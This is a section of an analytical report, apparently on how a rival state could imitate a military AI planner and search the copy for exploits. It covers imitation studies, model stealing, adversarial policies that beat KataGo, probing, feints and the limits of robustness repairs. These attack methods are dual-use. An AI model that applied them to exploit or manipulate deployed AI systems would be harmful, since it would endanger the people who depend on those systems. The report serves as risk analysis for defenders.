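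### Imitating chess players

Online chess is close to ideal for an imitator, because both players can see the whole board and the website records every move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) describes nine models called Maia, each trained on 12 million games between players of similar strength. The researchers tested the models on positions after the opening and left out moves that players made in a great hurry. The paper lists peak scores for five of the models, which at their best predicted between 51% and 53% of human moves.

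The chess engine Stockfish, which looks for the best move, matched 33% to 41% of human moves, and no version of another strong engine, Leela, matched more than 46%. A predictor that simply assumes players will choose good moves can therefore achieve most of Maia's accuracy. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes, although both predicted good moves more reliably than serious mistakes. Letting Maia calculate ahead when predicting a move lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, while showing it the last six moves by each player raised its accuracy by about three. Maia-3, a newer model, matches 57.1% of moves, according to *Amadeus* (2026).

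Those are models of typical players, but a rival wants to copy one particular planner, which is more like copying one person. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned Maia separately for 400 players and measured how the results depended on the number of games available.

| Games by the player | Moves matched by the general model | Moves matched by the personal model |
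|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

A thousand games contain tens of thousands of decisions, and with that much data the personal model was still worse than the general one. Even at 58%, the probability of predicting ten moves in a row would be only 0.4% if the errors were independent. (A chess player often has dozens of legal moves, so a planner with two or three realistic options should be easier to predict.)

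Other results are more encouraging for a rival. The personal models beat the general ones on moves of every quality, including blunders. Given 100 games by an unnamed player, the researchers could pick the right person out of 400 about 98% of the time by checking whose model predicted the moves best. Using only the blunders, they were right 99% of the time, so people's mistakes seem to be at least as distinctive as their good moves. The personal models kept their lead even by the thirtieth move, counting both sides, when only 0.02% of positions had appeared in the training data, so they hadn't simply memorised positions.

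The method worked less well in preliminary tests on grandmasters. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect this is because the strongest players tend to choose nearly optimal moves, which ordinary engines already predict. A very good military planner might similarly have few distinctive habits for an imitator to learn and few mistakes for a rival to exploit.

Later work needs far less data about the target. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) raised accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2% with only 20 games per player, a gain that had previously taken 5,000. The team first trained their model on a varied group of other players with long records, then matched each new player to the most similar member of this group and adjusted from there. The reduction applies only to the new player, since each member of the group had to supply around 2,500 games (*Toward Modeling Player-Specific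 Chess Behaviors*, 2026).

A rival could try the same approach by building several planners on different commercial models, running them through thousands of invented operations, and using the real planner's 20 or so observed operations to decide which one to adjust. This would work best if the real planner resembled one of them, and it would help little with behaviour that none of them shared. A gain of two percentage points is also small. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* argues that counting matched moves misses the natural variation in people's decisions, so a model could score well on this measure and still poorly predict how often a player would choose a different move.

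### Imitating software agents

Software can be easier to imitate than people. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) shows that attackers can replicate agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards, and use the replicas to attack the originals. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for copying such an agent without knowing how its developer trained it.

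They first trained 250 agents of their own for each of two simple games, using five families of training algorithm, and trained a classifier to recognise the family from a sequence of actions. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right, the classifier was right 82% of the time. They then trained a copy with the same algorithm as the target. They trained a second network to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the target's, and trained the copy to make the two hard to tell apart.

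In Cart-Pole, the best copies earned the same reward as the target. In one of the families tested, the copy's probabilities for each action were nearly identical to the target's in 97% of situations. Agents trained from scratch with the same algorithm behaved quite differently from the target, so imitation contributed to the copies' similarity. Copies that used the wrong algorithm rarely reached the target's reward.

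But balancing a pole on a cart involves only two possible actions and no hidden assets such as tankers. The attacker could also run the target as often as it liked and see everything the target saw. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker facing hidden information could use the part it can observe, but they didn't test this. They also describe copying a combination of several models as an unsolved problem, and most of the planners being tested combine several components.

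Another of their experiments suggests that a copy may not reproduce rare behaviour. They trained agents to give preset responses, as a hidden signature, in five artificial situations that would never come up in the normal game. The copies played the normal game as well as the originals but didn't reproduce the signature. A copy of a planner could likewise lack the planner's strangest mistakes if the situations that trigger them never occur while the planner is being observed.

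### Attackers who see only a little

Research on security games deals with an attacker who watches a defender's patrols before choosing a target. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) lists systems in use that schedule dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, fare inspections on the city's metro, and Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbour. In the standard model, the attacker knows how often the defender guards each target, but not which targets it is guarding on a given day.

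This assumes a very capable attacker. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues) models attackers who have made only a limited number of observations. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) notes that many attackers do little surveillance, and that some can't see the defence at all, for example when the police are in plain clothes. Watching also takes resources, so *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (An, Brown and colleagues) lets the attacker decide when to stop and strike. A rival that spends two years collecting 86 observations may find that the planner has changed.

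It would be risky for a planner's owner to rely on gaps in what a rival has observed. *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal against Diligent Attackers* shows that in zero-sum security games, a defender who always assumes a perfectly informed attacker does almost as well as possible against one who has made a reasonable number of observations. The owner would therefore gain little by tailoring its schedule to what it thinks the rival has missed, and could lose more if the rival had seen more than the owner thought.

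*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) similarly finds that when an attacker can strike with only one resource, the best strategy against an attacker who can observe the defender's probabilities is usually also sound against one who can't. This often fails when the attacker has several resources, as an army or navy normally would, and the defender then has to consider how likely it is that the attacker is watching.

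An attacker can make up for a short record of past operations by watching the current one. In *Adversarial patrolling games* (Vorobeychik, An and Tambe, 2012), the attacker sees where a patrol is now and works out where it could go next. Similarly, a rival that sees a convoy leave port can rule out many of the planner's options, even if it has never observed the planner before.

### Where a rival might find more data

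No published study appears to have tried to reconstruct a military planner from field observations, so the value of different kinds of record is a matter of judgement. Exercises are an obvious place to look because they rehearse a war. A field exercise like the one at Fort Irwin moves real units that a satellite could see, but when a headquarters fights a simulated enemy, as in Pacific Sentry, most of the decisions stay on its computers. Even in a field exercise, the rival would have to work out which orders came from the planner and which from the script. The owner might also be acting partly to mislead observers, since there are ways to hide one's goals from them.

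Patrols are more frequent and easier to compare. A year of daily patrols would give 365 observations, enough for a decent estimate of how a planner divides patrols between two areas. But patrol schedules may reveal little about how the planner would handle a landing, and a different program may be writing them.

Air-defence reactions are probably the easiest responses to link to the situations that prompted them. An aircraft approaches, and the defender switches on a radar, launches fighters or does nothing, often within minutes. The side that sent the aircraft knows exactly what it did, so fewer of the planner's inputs are hidden. But standing rules or a duty officer may decide the response without consulting a planner.

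Drone warfare could supply thousands of launches, routes and targets in a few weeks, and under wartime conditions. The numbers would flatter the record, though, because one plan may send out a hundred drones. Suppose that a rival records 1,000 drone flights in ten raids of 100. If the correlation between flights in the same raid is 0.5, the effective number of independent observations is

1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 20.

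If the planner chose every drone's route in a raid with a single decision, the rival would have only ten.

### Probing

A rival can create useful situations, rather than wait for them, by sending a ship or aircraft to see how the defender responds. The attackers in *Security Games with Information Leakage* similarly approach a chosen target to gather information before attacking. For an imitator, probing is a crude version of DAgger, because it puts the real planner in situations where the surrogate's answer is in doubt.

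A rival that chooses which situations to test can need far fewer observations. Suppose the defender launches fighters when an aircraft comes within a fixed distance, somewhere between 0 and 128 kilometres. The rival first flies to 64 kilometres away. If fighters launch, it tries 96 next, and if they don't, it tries 32. Each flight halves the remaining range, so seven flights locate the threshold to within a kilometre. If the defender's response is partly random, or depends on a tanker that the rival can't see, the rival would need many flights at each distance.

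Probing can also help distinguish between goals that fit the same record. In the example of the two routes, the rival could hold a naval exercise across the southern route to lengthen it, and watch whether the convoys moved north. The rival would then learn about w without waiting for a minefield.

These gains require giving up secrecy, which is the main attraction of searching offline. The owner sees every probe and may work out what the rival is interested in. It could have people choose the response instead of the planner, hold back its usual response, or give a deliberately misleading one. Some probes are also dangerous. A flight meant to measure a reaction can get shot down, and a large enough movement of ships could start the war that the rival was only preparing for.

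A rival might therefore use probes sparingly, to choose between surrogates it has already built. If it had 16 candidates and could find probes that each split the remaining candidates in half by predicted response, four probes would be enough to pick one. But it couldn't safely stage a landing force gathering in the north while the defender's tankers were out of action, so it couldn't distinguish candidates that differed only in that situation.

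## How are weaknesses searched for on a copy, and what has been found?

A rival could look for exploits by inventing situations and checking how the surrogate responds, but researchers who study games have a more powerful method. They freeze the program they want to beat, called the victim, so that it stops learning. They then have a second program, the attacker, play against it many thousands of times, and reward the attacker only for winning. Because the attacker only has to beat this one opponent, it doesn't have to become good at the game.

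Freezing the victim makes its weaknesses much easier to find, because a victim that kept learning might fix a weakness as soon as the attacker used it. *Approximate exploitability* explains that a frozen victim is part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker can approach a best response through ordinary reinforcement learning.

The attacker also gains from predicting the victim's next move. Game programs normally plan ahead by assuming that the opponent will reply well. Suppose an attacker can choose between a safe move, which wins 30% of the time, and a trap, which wins 95% of the time if the victim falls for it and 5% if it doesn't. An ordinary program would expect a good reply, value the trap at 5% and play safe. But if a copy shows that the victim falls for the trap 80% of the time, the trap is worth

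0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77.

The copy can be imperfect, because the trap beats the safe move as long as the real victim falls for it more than about 28% of the time.

The attacker's reward also affects what the search finds. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested attackers in a game where players collect coins and one player's loss isn't always the other's gain. One type of attacker learned to collect no coins, which left every victim with a score of zero but revealed nothing about the victims' weaknesses. A newer method that avoids such sabotage exposed a weakness in one victim, which relied on the two players always moving around each other clockwise. A rival that rewarded its attacker only for the defender's losses might similarly get plans that ruined both sides.

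*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attackers that try to make a game-playing model reply with an illegal move, rather than trying to beat it. One attacker picks the legal move that leads the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another uses a probe to read the model's internal picture of the board and picks the move that makes this picture least accurate. The second attacker needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a rival that could only buy answers couldn't use it. For a planner, the equivalent of an illegal move might be an order to a unit that the enemy has already destroyed.

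Some searches do not use a trained attacker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches directly for situations in which an agent fails. It uses quality-diversity search, which collects many different solutions instead of keeping only the best one. A rival would benefit from finding many different weaknesses, since the owner might repair any one of them before a war.

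### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The program usually also looks ahead before moving, and the number of "visits" measures how much it looks ahead.

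The researchers gave their attacker gray-box access: it could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but couldn't read the weights or compute gradients through the network. A rival with stolen weights would have more access. Because KataGo is open source, the attacker trained against an exact copy of its target.

The first attacker won through something close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo used, a few of the attacker's stray stones could stop KataGo from scoring a large area it seemed to control. The attacker got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well and won on points. After training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without look-ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all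 of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the attack against the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The new attacker lets KataGo form a large ring of stones around a small group of its stones, while surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring if it reacted early, but it treats the ring as safe until the attacker is about to capture it. For most of the game, KataGo gives itself a better than 99% chance of winning, often until one move before it loses the ring. A commander who checked a planner's confidence before following its advice would get no warning of a mistake like this.

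| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | With the passing repair | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | With the passing repair | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, a single move can take over an hour on a high-end home computer, so more look-ahead is a slow and only partial defence. The attacker gained nothing from looking ahead beyond about 600 visits.

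Training the second attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or about three weeks on 100 of them. This was less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker beats KataGo without having learned to play Go well. Human amateurs who would lose to KataGo can beat the attacker.

Having a copy of KataGo wasn't enough to reveal either weakness. The program had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals practised with it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either one before them. A rival that only asked a stolen planner a few hundred sensible questions might similarly conclude that it was sound.

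Training an attacker against a planner might cost more than testing invented situations. If training took a million simulated campaigns of 20 decisions each, with 4,000 tokens per decision, the planner would process 80 billion tokens. That would cost about $400,000 at the price RAND estimated in 2024, which is very little for a state. The rival would also need a simulator to determine who won each campaign, and the attacker could learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes instead of the planner's.

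Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But they chose KataGo partly because they expected it to be especially hard to exploit, since it was far better than any human and had trained in a game where the opponent is always trying to win. If those traits do make a system harder to exploit, planners that are less capable and have less practice against opponents may be easier to attack.

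### What carried over to other programs

An exploit transfers if it is found on one model and also works against another. An attacker trained to beat KataGo won, without further training, only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Both opponents played at full strength, which the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, gives as up to 40,000 visits per move for Leela Zero and 80,000 rollouts, a similar measure, for ELF OpenGo.

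The attacker did badly partly because it still chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, and the other two programs kept replying differently. Its 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo is still surprisingly high for a player that loses to amateurs, since an ordinary player of that strength would almost never win. The other two programs therefore probably share some of KataGo's weakness.

People transferred the idea much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, studied the attacker's games and learned to set up the ring himself. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have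 since used the ring to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

A person who understands the weakness can adjust to how a program responds, whereas the attacking program had learned the habits of one particular opponent. If a rival's surrogate is mediocre, a sequence of moves that works on it may fail against the real planner while the general idea behind the sequence still works. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn a weakness from an open-source system and use it against a closed one. But the rival's officers would first have to understand why the sequence worked, and some exploits may be much harder to explain than a ring of stones.

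Different versions of the same program also had different weaknesses. An attacker that could beat the strongest version of KataGo also beat one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not a much earlier one. An attacker trained only against that early version did poorly against both later ones. If a planner's owner kept training it after a rival stole a copy, the rival's exploits could stop working even if the owner never discovered them.

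### When the stronger program is easier to exploit

*Approximate exploitability* compares two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go program, that differed in how they learned to estimate the winner. One won about 77% of its games against the other. But when the researchers trained attackers against both, the stronger version lost about 40% of its games to them and the weaker one about 20%. A military that chose between two planners by having them fight each other could therefore pick the one that was easier to exploit.

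The result also depended heavily on how the attacker trained. Its win rate rose to around 90% when the researchers first trained it against a victim that barely looked ahead, then gradually increased the victim's look-ahead to the full 800 simulations per move. (Wang and colleagues, describing the same experiments, report win rates of 90% against a victim without look-ahead and 65% against one using 800 simulations.) An owner who stopped after the first search would have thought the program much safer than it was.

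The same problem appears in poker. A reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong program for two-player poker, lost about 1.26 big blinds per hand to a trained attacker. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets, and a player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75 of one on average. An older search method won 0.76 big blinds per hand from the original Slumbot when allowed to bet freely. When researchers limited it to the most passive moves until the third round of betting, it won 3.76. The restriction probably helped because the method had been choosing badly when it had more options.

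This kind of search doesn't require an exact copy. *Approximate exploitability* suggests training an imitation to predict the victim's replies when the victim is slow to answer or the attacker can see only its actions. This makes the attack less effective, but it can still reveal a weakness. In that paper's Go experiments and in those by Wang and colleagues, the attacker predicted replies using only the victim's network, although the real victim also looked ahead. But both attackers trained in games against the actual victim, which a rival with only an imitation couldn't do.

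The same paper also suggests that owners might worry less about worst cases if attackers have little access to the system. An owner that suspected its planner had been stolen could no longer count on attackers having such limited access.

### Kramnik's copy of Deep Fritz

A player who has a copy can still fail to win. In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, the world chess champion, did not win an eight-game match in Bahrain against the program Deep Fritz, although he reportedly had a copy to practise with beforehand. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, only the preferences in Fritz's opening book, its store of prepared first moves, could change, so Kramnik should have known unusually well how it would play the rest of the game.

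He scored two and a half points in the first three games and led 3–1 after four. In the fifth, ChessBase reports, he was under considerable pressure and had 15 minutes left to make six moves when he played "the worst blunder of his career". He lost a piece and resigned almost immediately. The match ended 4–4, with two wins each and four draws, according to ChessBase's *Fritz Defends to Draw Game 8 and the Match!* (2002).

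It's impossible to tell how much the copy helped. Kramnik's strong start is consistent with good preparation, but eight games are too few to rule out that he would have scored the same without the copy. As the fifth game showed, predicting an opponent doesn't prevent one's own mistakes, so a rival that knew exactly how the defender's planner would respond to a feint could still carry out the feint badly.

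The copy may also have been less accurate than it seems. For the match, Fritz ran on an eight-processor machine, which was presumably faster than the one Kramnik practised on. A faster machine can look further ahead in the same time and may choose a different move. Kramnik was also preparing as a human player, while KataGo's attackers learned from a huge number of automated games. The match is therefore better evidence about practising against a copy than about training a program to beat it.

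### Can the owner find the weaknesses first?

A planner's owner has the planner itself, so it could search for weaknesses before a rival does and train the planner to avoid them. KataGo's developers tried this after the attack became public. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from positions in which a player was building the ring. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits per move.

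But the repair didn't last once the attacker resumed training. After another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired versions, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and seven out of 40 at 100,000. It still used the ring, in a slightly different way. Wang and colleagues note that each percentage point of win rate had come to take more compute, so a lot more training against the attack might eventually make it require too much compute to be practical.

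Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that hope with three repairs. In the first, KataGo's developers continued training it on ring positions and kept adding new examples. In the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training, each time training the victim against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved victim. The victim played about 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, so that it would still play well against normal opponents.

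For their third repair, the researchers changed the type of neural network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, which could explain why it misjudges a large ring. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough look-ahead, it played at the level of top humans and won two of three games against professionals.

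New attackers beat all three.

| Repair | New attacker | Visits per move by the repaired program | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More positions added, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | The last attacker, using a ring | 65,536 | 42% |
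| The same program | A fresh attacker, using a ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which did not involve rings, the attacker got KataGo to give up two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves that the rule forbids. Training this attacker took only 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

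The arms race did provide some protection. The final victim beat all the earlier attackers, and the fresh attacker's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. However, training the fresh attacker took less than 5% as much compute as training the victim. The last attacker from the arms race took 26% as much and still won two games in five when the victim looked much further ahead. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the victim to resist them, so an owner that ran such a race would use most of its compute searching for attacks on its own system.

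The attacked programs seem to have learned each attack too narrowly. To a human, the rings differed only slightly in size, position or the stones inside them, and were about equally easy to defend against. But a slightly different ring could still fool a program that had trained on earlier ones. A planner might similarly learn to hold back its reserve when a landing force gathers in the north, but still commit it too early when the force gathers in the north-west.

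The transformer's failure suggests that the type of network wasn't the main cause. Even the original KataGo attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program practises against a copy of itself. The copy has no reason to build a ring if it also misjudges who is winning there. A military planner trained only against its own model of the enemy could have the same problem.

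These experiments are somewhat reassuring for owners. Defending against a known attack took little effort, and the new attackers succeeded because they could train against the repaired programs. A rival with an old copy couldn't train against the repaired version. If the owner had found and repaired the same weakness, the rival's exploit would probably fail, and the rival might not learn this until it tried the exploit. But the owner wouldn't know which weakness the rival had found, and the rival would need only one that the owner had missed.

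An owner can also look inside the model. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal calculations for a ring with those for nearly the same position with the ring broken. Clear differences appeared in a few parts of one layer, and training on ring positions changed those same parts. A developer might use the same comparison to check whether a repair had affected the right calculation, but only if it already knew about the ring.

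### Newer repairs

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types of network by alternating convolutional layers, which are good at local patterns, with transformer layers. They trained the result on a million games between strong human players. They then had the original KataGo attacker play from 24 positions that already contained a ring, 30 times each. The attacker won 70% of games against a purely convolutional network trained on the same games, but 24% against the combined one.

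This is a large improvement, and the combined network also played better against normal opponents. But the 24% measures only how well one old attack transfers. Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against the combined network, and one might do much better. KataGo's developers had also reduced the original attacker's success, to zero in one test, and new attackers still beat the program.

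Work on other games is also encouraging but limited. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* reports that training against its new attackers made agents in small test games harder to exploit. Tseng and colleagues suggest using methods that look for balanced strategies, which have worked in poker and Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. They also suggest updating the victim while an attacker is trying to learn its weaknesses. An owner couldn't use this defence against a rival searching offline on a copy, because the owner wouldn't see the rival's attempts.

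### Testing military systems

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is paying for a military version of this kind of testing. Its *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) as a 24-month programme to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. The team will run repeated exercises in battlefield conditions and develop new attacks as it goes. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract for part of the work.

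SABER covers autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could field within one to three years, but it doesn't cover planners. Its red team may have to fool several sensors on one vehicle at once, such as cameras and laser rangefinders. An attack on a planner could instead use real ships and aircraft that every sensor reports correctly.

According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will receive different amounts of information about the systems it attacks, so that DARPA can measure how much access matters. A planner's owner could run the same experiment by giving one team the weights, another only the base model, and a third only records of past exercises. Comparing the exploits each team found would show the owner which of these would be most dangerous for a rival to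 obtain.

According to DARPA's *SABER* page, nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". Most researchers have tested their attacks in simulations or under controlled conditions, often with full access to the AI they were attacking.

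## Would an exploit found on a copy work in war?

Suppose a rival's offline search has found the feint from the opening example, in which a landing force gathers in the north while tankers are scarce and the surrogate puts the defender's reserve in the wrong place. Several more things would have to go right before the feint helped the rival in a war.

| What has to happen | Illustrative probability | How it could fail |
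|---|---|---|
| The real planner still makes the mistake | 0.6 | The owner has changed the model, or only the surrogate ever made the mistake |
| The mistake costs the defender as much as it did in the rival's simulator | 0.7 | The simulator left something out |
| The rival can create the situation | 0.7 | A storm scatters the ships, or more tankers arrive |
| The planner receives the picture that the rival intended | 0.7 | The defender's sensors miss the landing force |
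| Commanders follow the recommendation in time | 0.7 | An officer objects |

These probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the steps above it have succeeded. Their product is 0.6 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.14, so the feint would work about one time in seven, even though each step is more likely than not to succeed. If each 0.7 were 0.9, it would work about 39% of the time.

The average gain from causing the mistake also has to exceed what the rival gives up to attempt it. Suppose a misplaced reserve is worth 100 points to the rival, and staging the feint loses it 10 points by taking ships away from the main attack. If the feint works 14.4% of the time, the rival gains 4.4 points on average. If commanders followed the planner only 30% of the time, the feint would work 6% of the time and the rival would lose about 4 points on average. The rival should also consider an ordinary feint that its own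 staff could devise without a copy. If that feint required the same sacrifice and worked 10% of the time, it would break even, so the copy would have added 4.4 points, before subtracting the cost of getting it.

The simulator is a weak point because the rival uses it to decide which of the planner's choices are mistakes. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few tactical or operational combat models, other than physics-based ones, have been adequately validated. A rival should therefore have more confidence in an exploit that depends on how far a fighter can fly than in one that depends on how fast a brigade recovers from a surprise. Even a perfect simulator would leave some uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues compare this to tossing a fair coin many times, which shows that heads comes up half the time but doesn't help predict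 the next toss. A simulator might correctly show that the misplaced reserve loses the defender a port in seven wars out of ten, but the exploit could still fail in the one war the rival fights.

They also warn that AI systems tend to fail in conditions unlike those in their training. Models that had predicted shopping and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A war could likewise cause a planner developed in peacetime to fail. This would probably give an enemy more mistakes to exploit, but the copy would be a poor guide to those mistakes unless it made them too.

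The rival can create part of the situation by moving its own ships north, but the tankers belong to the defender, so it would have to wait for a shortage or cause one. Attacking tankers might start the war before the feint was ready.

The defender's software then has to interpret what its sensors detect. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, describes how this went wrong in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time it discarded its record of her movements, so it had too little history to predict that she would cross its path. A planner that relied on similar software might treat a staged landing force as a series of unrelated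 ships. The feint would then fail because the defender's system was worse than the rival had assumed.

### RAND's field experiments

Zhang and colleagues studied whether attacks described in academic papers would help an army hide something valuable from AI that searches photographs, radar images and intercepted speech. They assumed that the attacker would have to change something in the physical world, because an attacker who could alter data inside the defender's network could do more destructive things there.

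In one experiment, researchers designed patterns to confuse three object-detection models, using complete knowledge of each. Adding the patterns to images digitally cut detection rates to nearly zero. The researchers also attached printed patterns to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. These stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer capture them clearly. A pattern might have to be the size of a football field to work against a distant surveillance aircraft. Even if a pattern worked on 99% of video frames, software that checked 30 frames a second would still identify a moving vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds.

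Crude methods sometimes worked better than sophisticated ones. A speaker-recognition system correctly identified an average of 82% of voice clips. Carefully calculated, barely audible noise reduced this to 70%, ordinary static to 56%, and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the inventors of the sophisticated attack designed it to fool transcription software. On radar images, simulated metal reflectors on vehicles lowered a model's detection score from 57% to 32%, but retraining brought it back to 56%. Real reflectors would also draw attention to the area. The team couldn't reproduce some published attacks at all, and suspects that their inventors reported only the best examples.

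The study concludes that attacks designed to hide objects are less dangerous to the US military than academic research implies. They require a lot of knowledge about the target, they often can't be carried out in the field, and there are usually cheaper ways to get the same result. A rival with a surrogate planner would have some of the same problems, because it can type any situation into the surrogate but in a war would have to create that situation with real ships and aircraft. However, the study deliberately left out decoys and other kinds of deception, which would include the northern feint.

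Zhang and colleagues compare military AI to the radio and radar equipment of the Second World War. The Allied and Axis powers kept finding ways to defeat each other's devices, and both used equipment they knew the enemy might defeat. A side gained an advantage by being faster to notice that a device had stopped working, withdraw it and issue something new. On this view, a planner can make exploitable mistakes as long as its owner notices and corrects them faster than an enemy can benefit from them.

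### Mistakes that don't need precise inputs

An exploit based on a planner's mistake may be much less fragile than a pattern printed on a Jeep. If the planner consistently sends its reserve towards any large landing force, for example, the rival may not have to control the details.

An exploit might depend on five features of the situation, including the number of landing ships and their distance from a port. If the exploit works only within narrow limits, and the rival has a 50% chance of getting each feature right, the rival will get all five right 3% of the time. If wider limits raise the chance for each feature to 95%, the rival will get all five right 77% of the time.

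The rival can measure these limits on the surrogate. It could test each exploit, such as the feint, 1,000 times with some ships missing, some reports late and some positions wrong, and discard any that worked fewer than 900 times. This would raise the probabilities of two steps in the chain, creating the situation and getting the intended picture to the planner, but not those of the other three.

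Some evidence suggests that AI systems have weaknesses that persist across situations. In Payne's nuclear games, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive under deadlines in several scenarios, and people who understood the weakness in KataGo, a Go program, could beat it without copying the attacker's exact moves. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether military AI planners have equally consistent preferences.

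The owner is also more likely to notice a broad weakness. A staff that runs 60 exercises has a 95% chance of seeing a mistake at least once if it appears in one exercise out of 20, but less than a 1% chance if it appears in one out of 10,000. The best exploits for a rival would therefore work in a wide range of situations that seldom come up in peacetime. One example might be a mistake that the planner makes only when tankers are scarce, since exercises may not simulate heavy tanker losses and an enemy could cause them in war.

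### How quickly a surrogate can go out of date

In 2026 the Pentagon replaced one of its main language models. On 27 February, after the dispute over Anthropic's terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to phase out the company's products. Anthropic was then the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes a 6 March memo that gave commanders 180 days to remove the company's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. The department's chief information officer would consider exemptions only for critical activities with no viable alternative.

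The replacement was slow. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in mid-March that even starting the transition in operations against Iran would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quotes a contractor's chief executive as saying that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir's Maven software also used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

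It is still unclear when particular systems switched models. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that all of Maven's had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But people familiar with the matter said that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and several described Claude as part of Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

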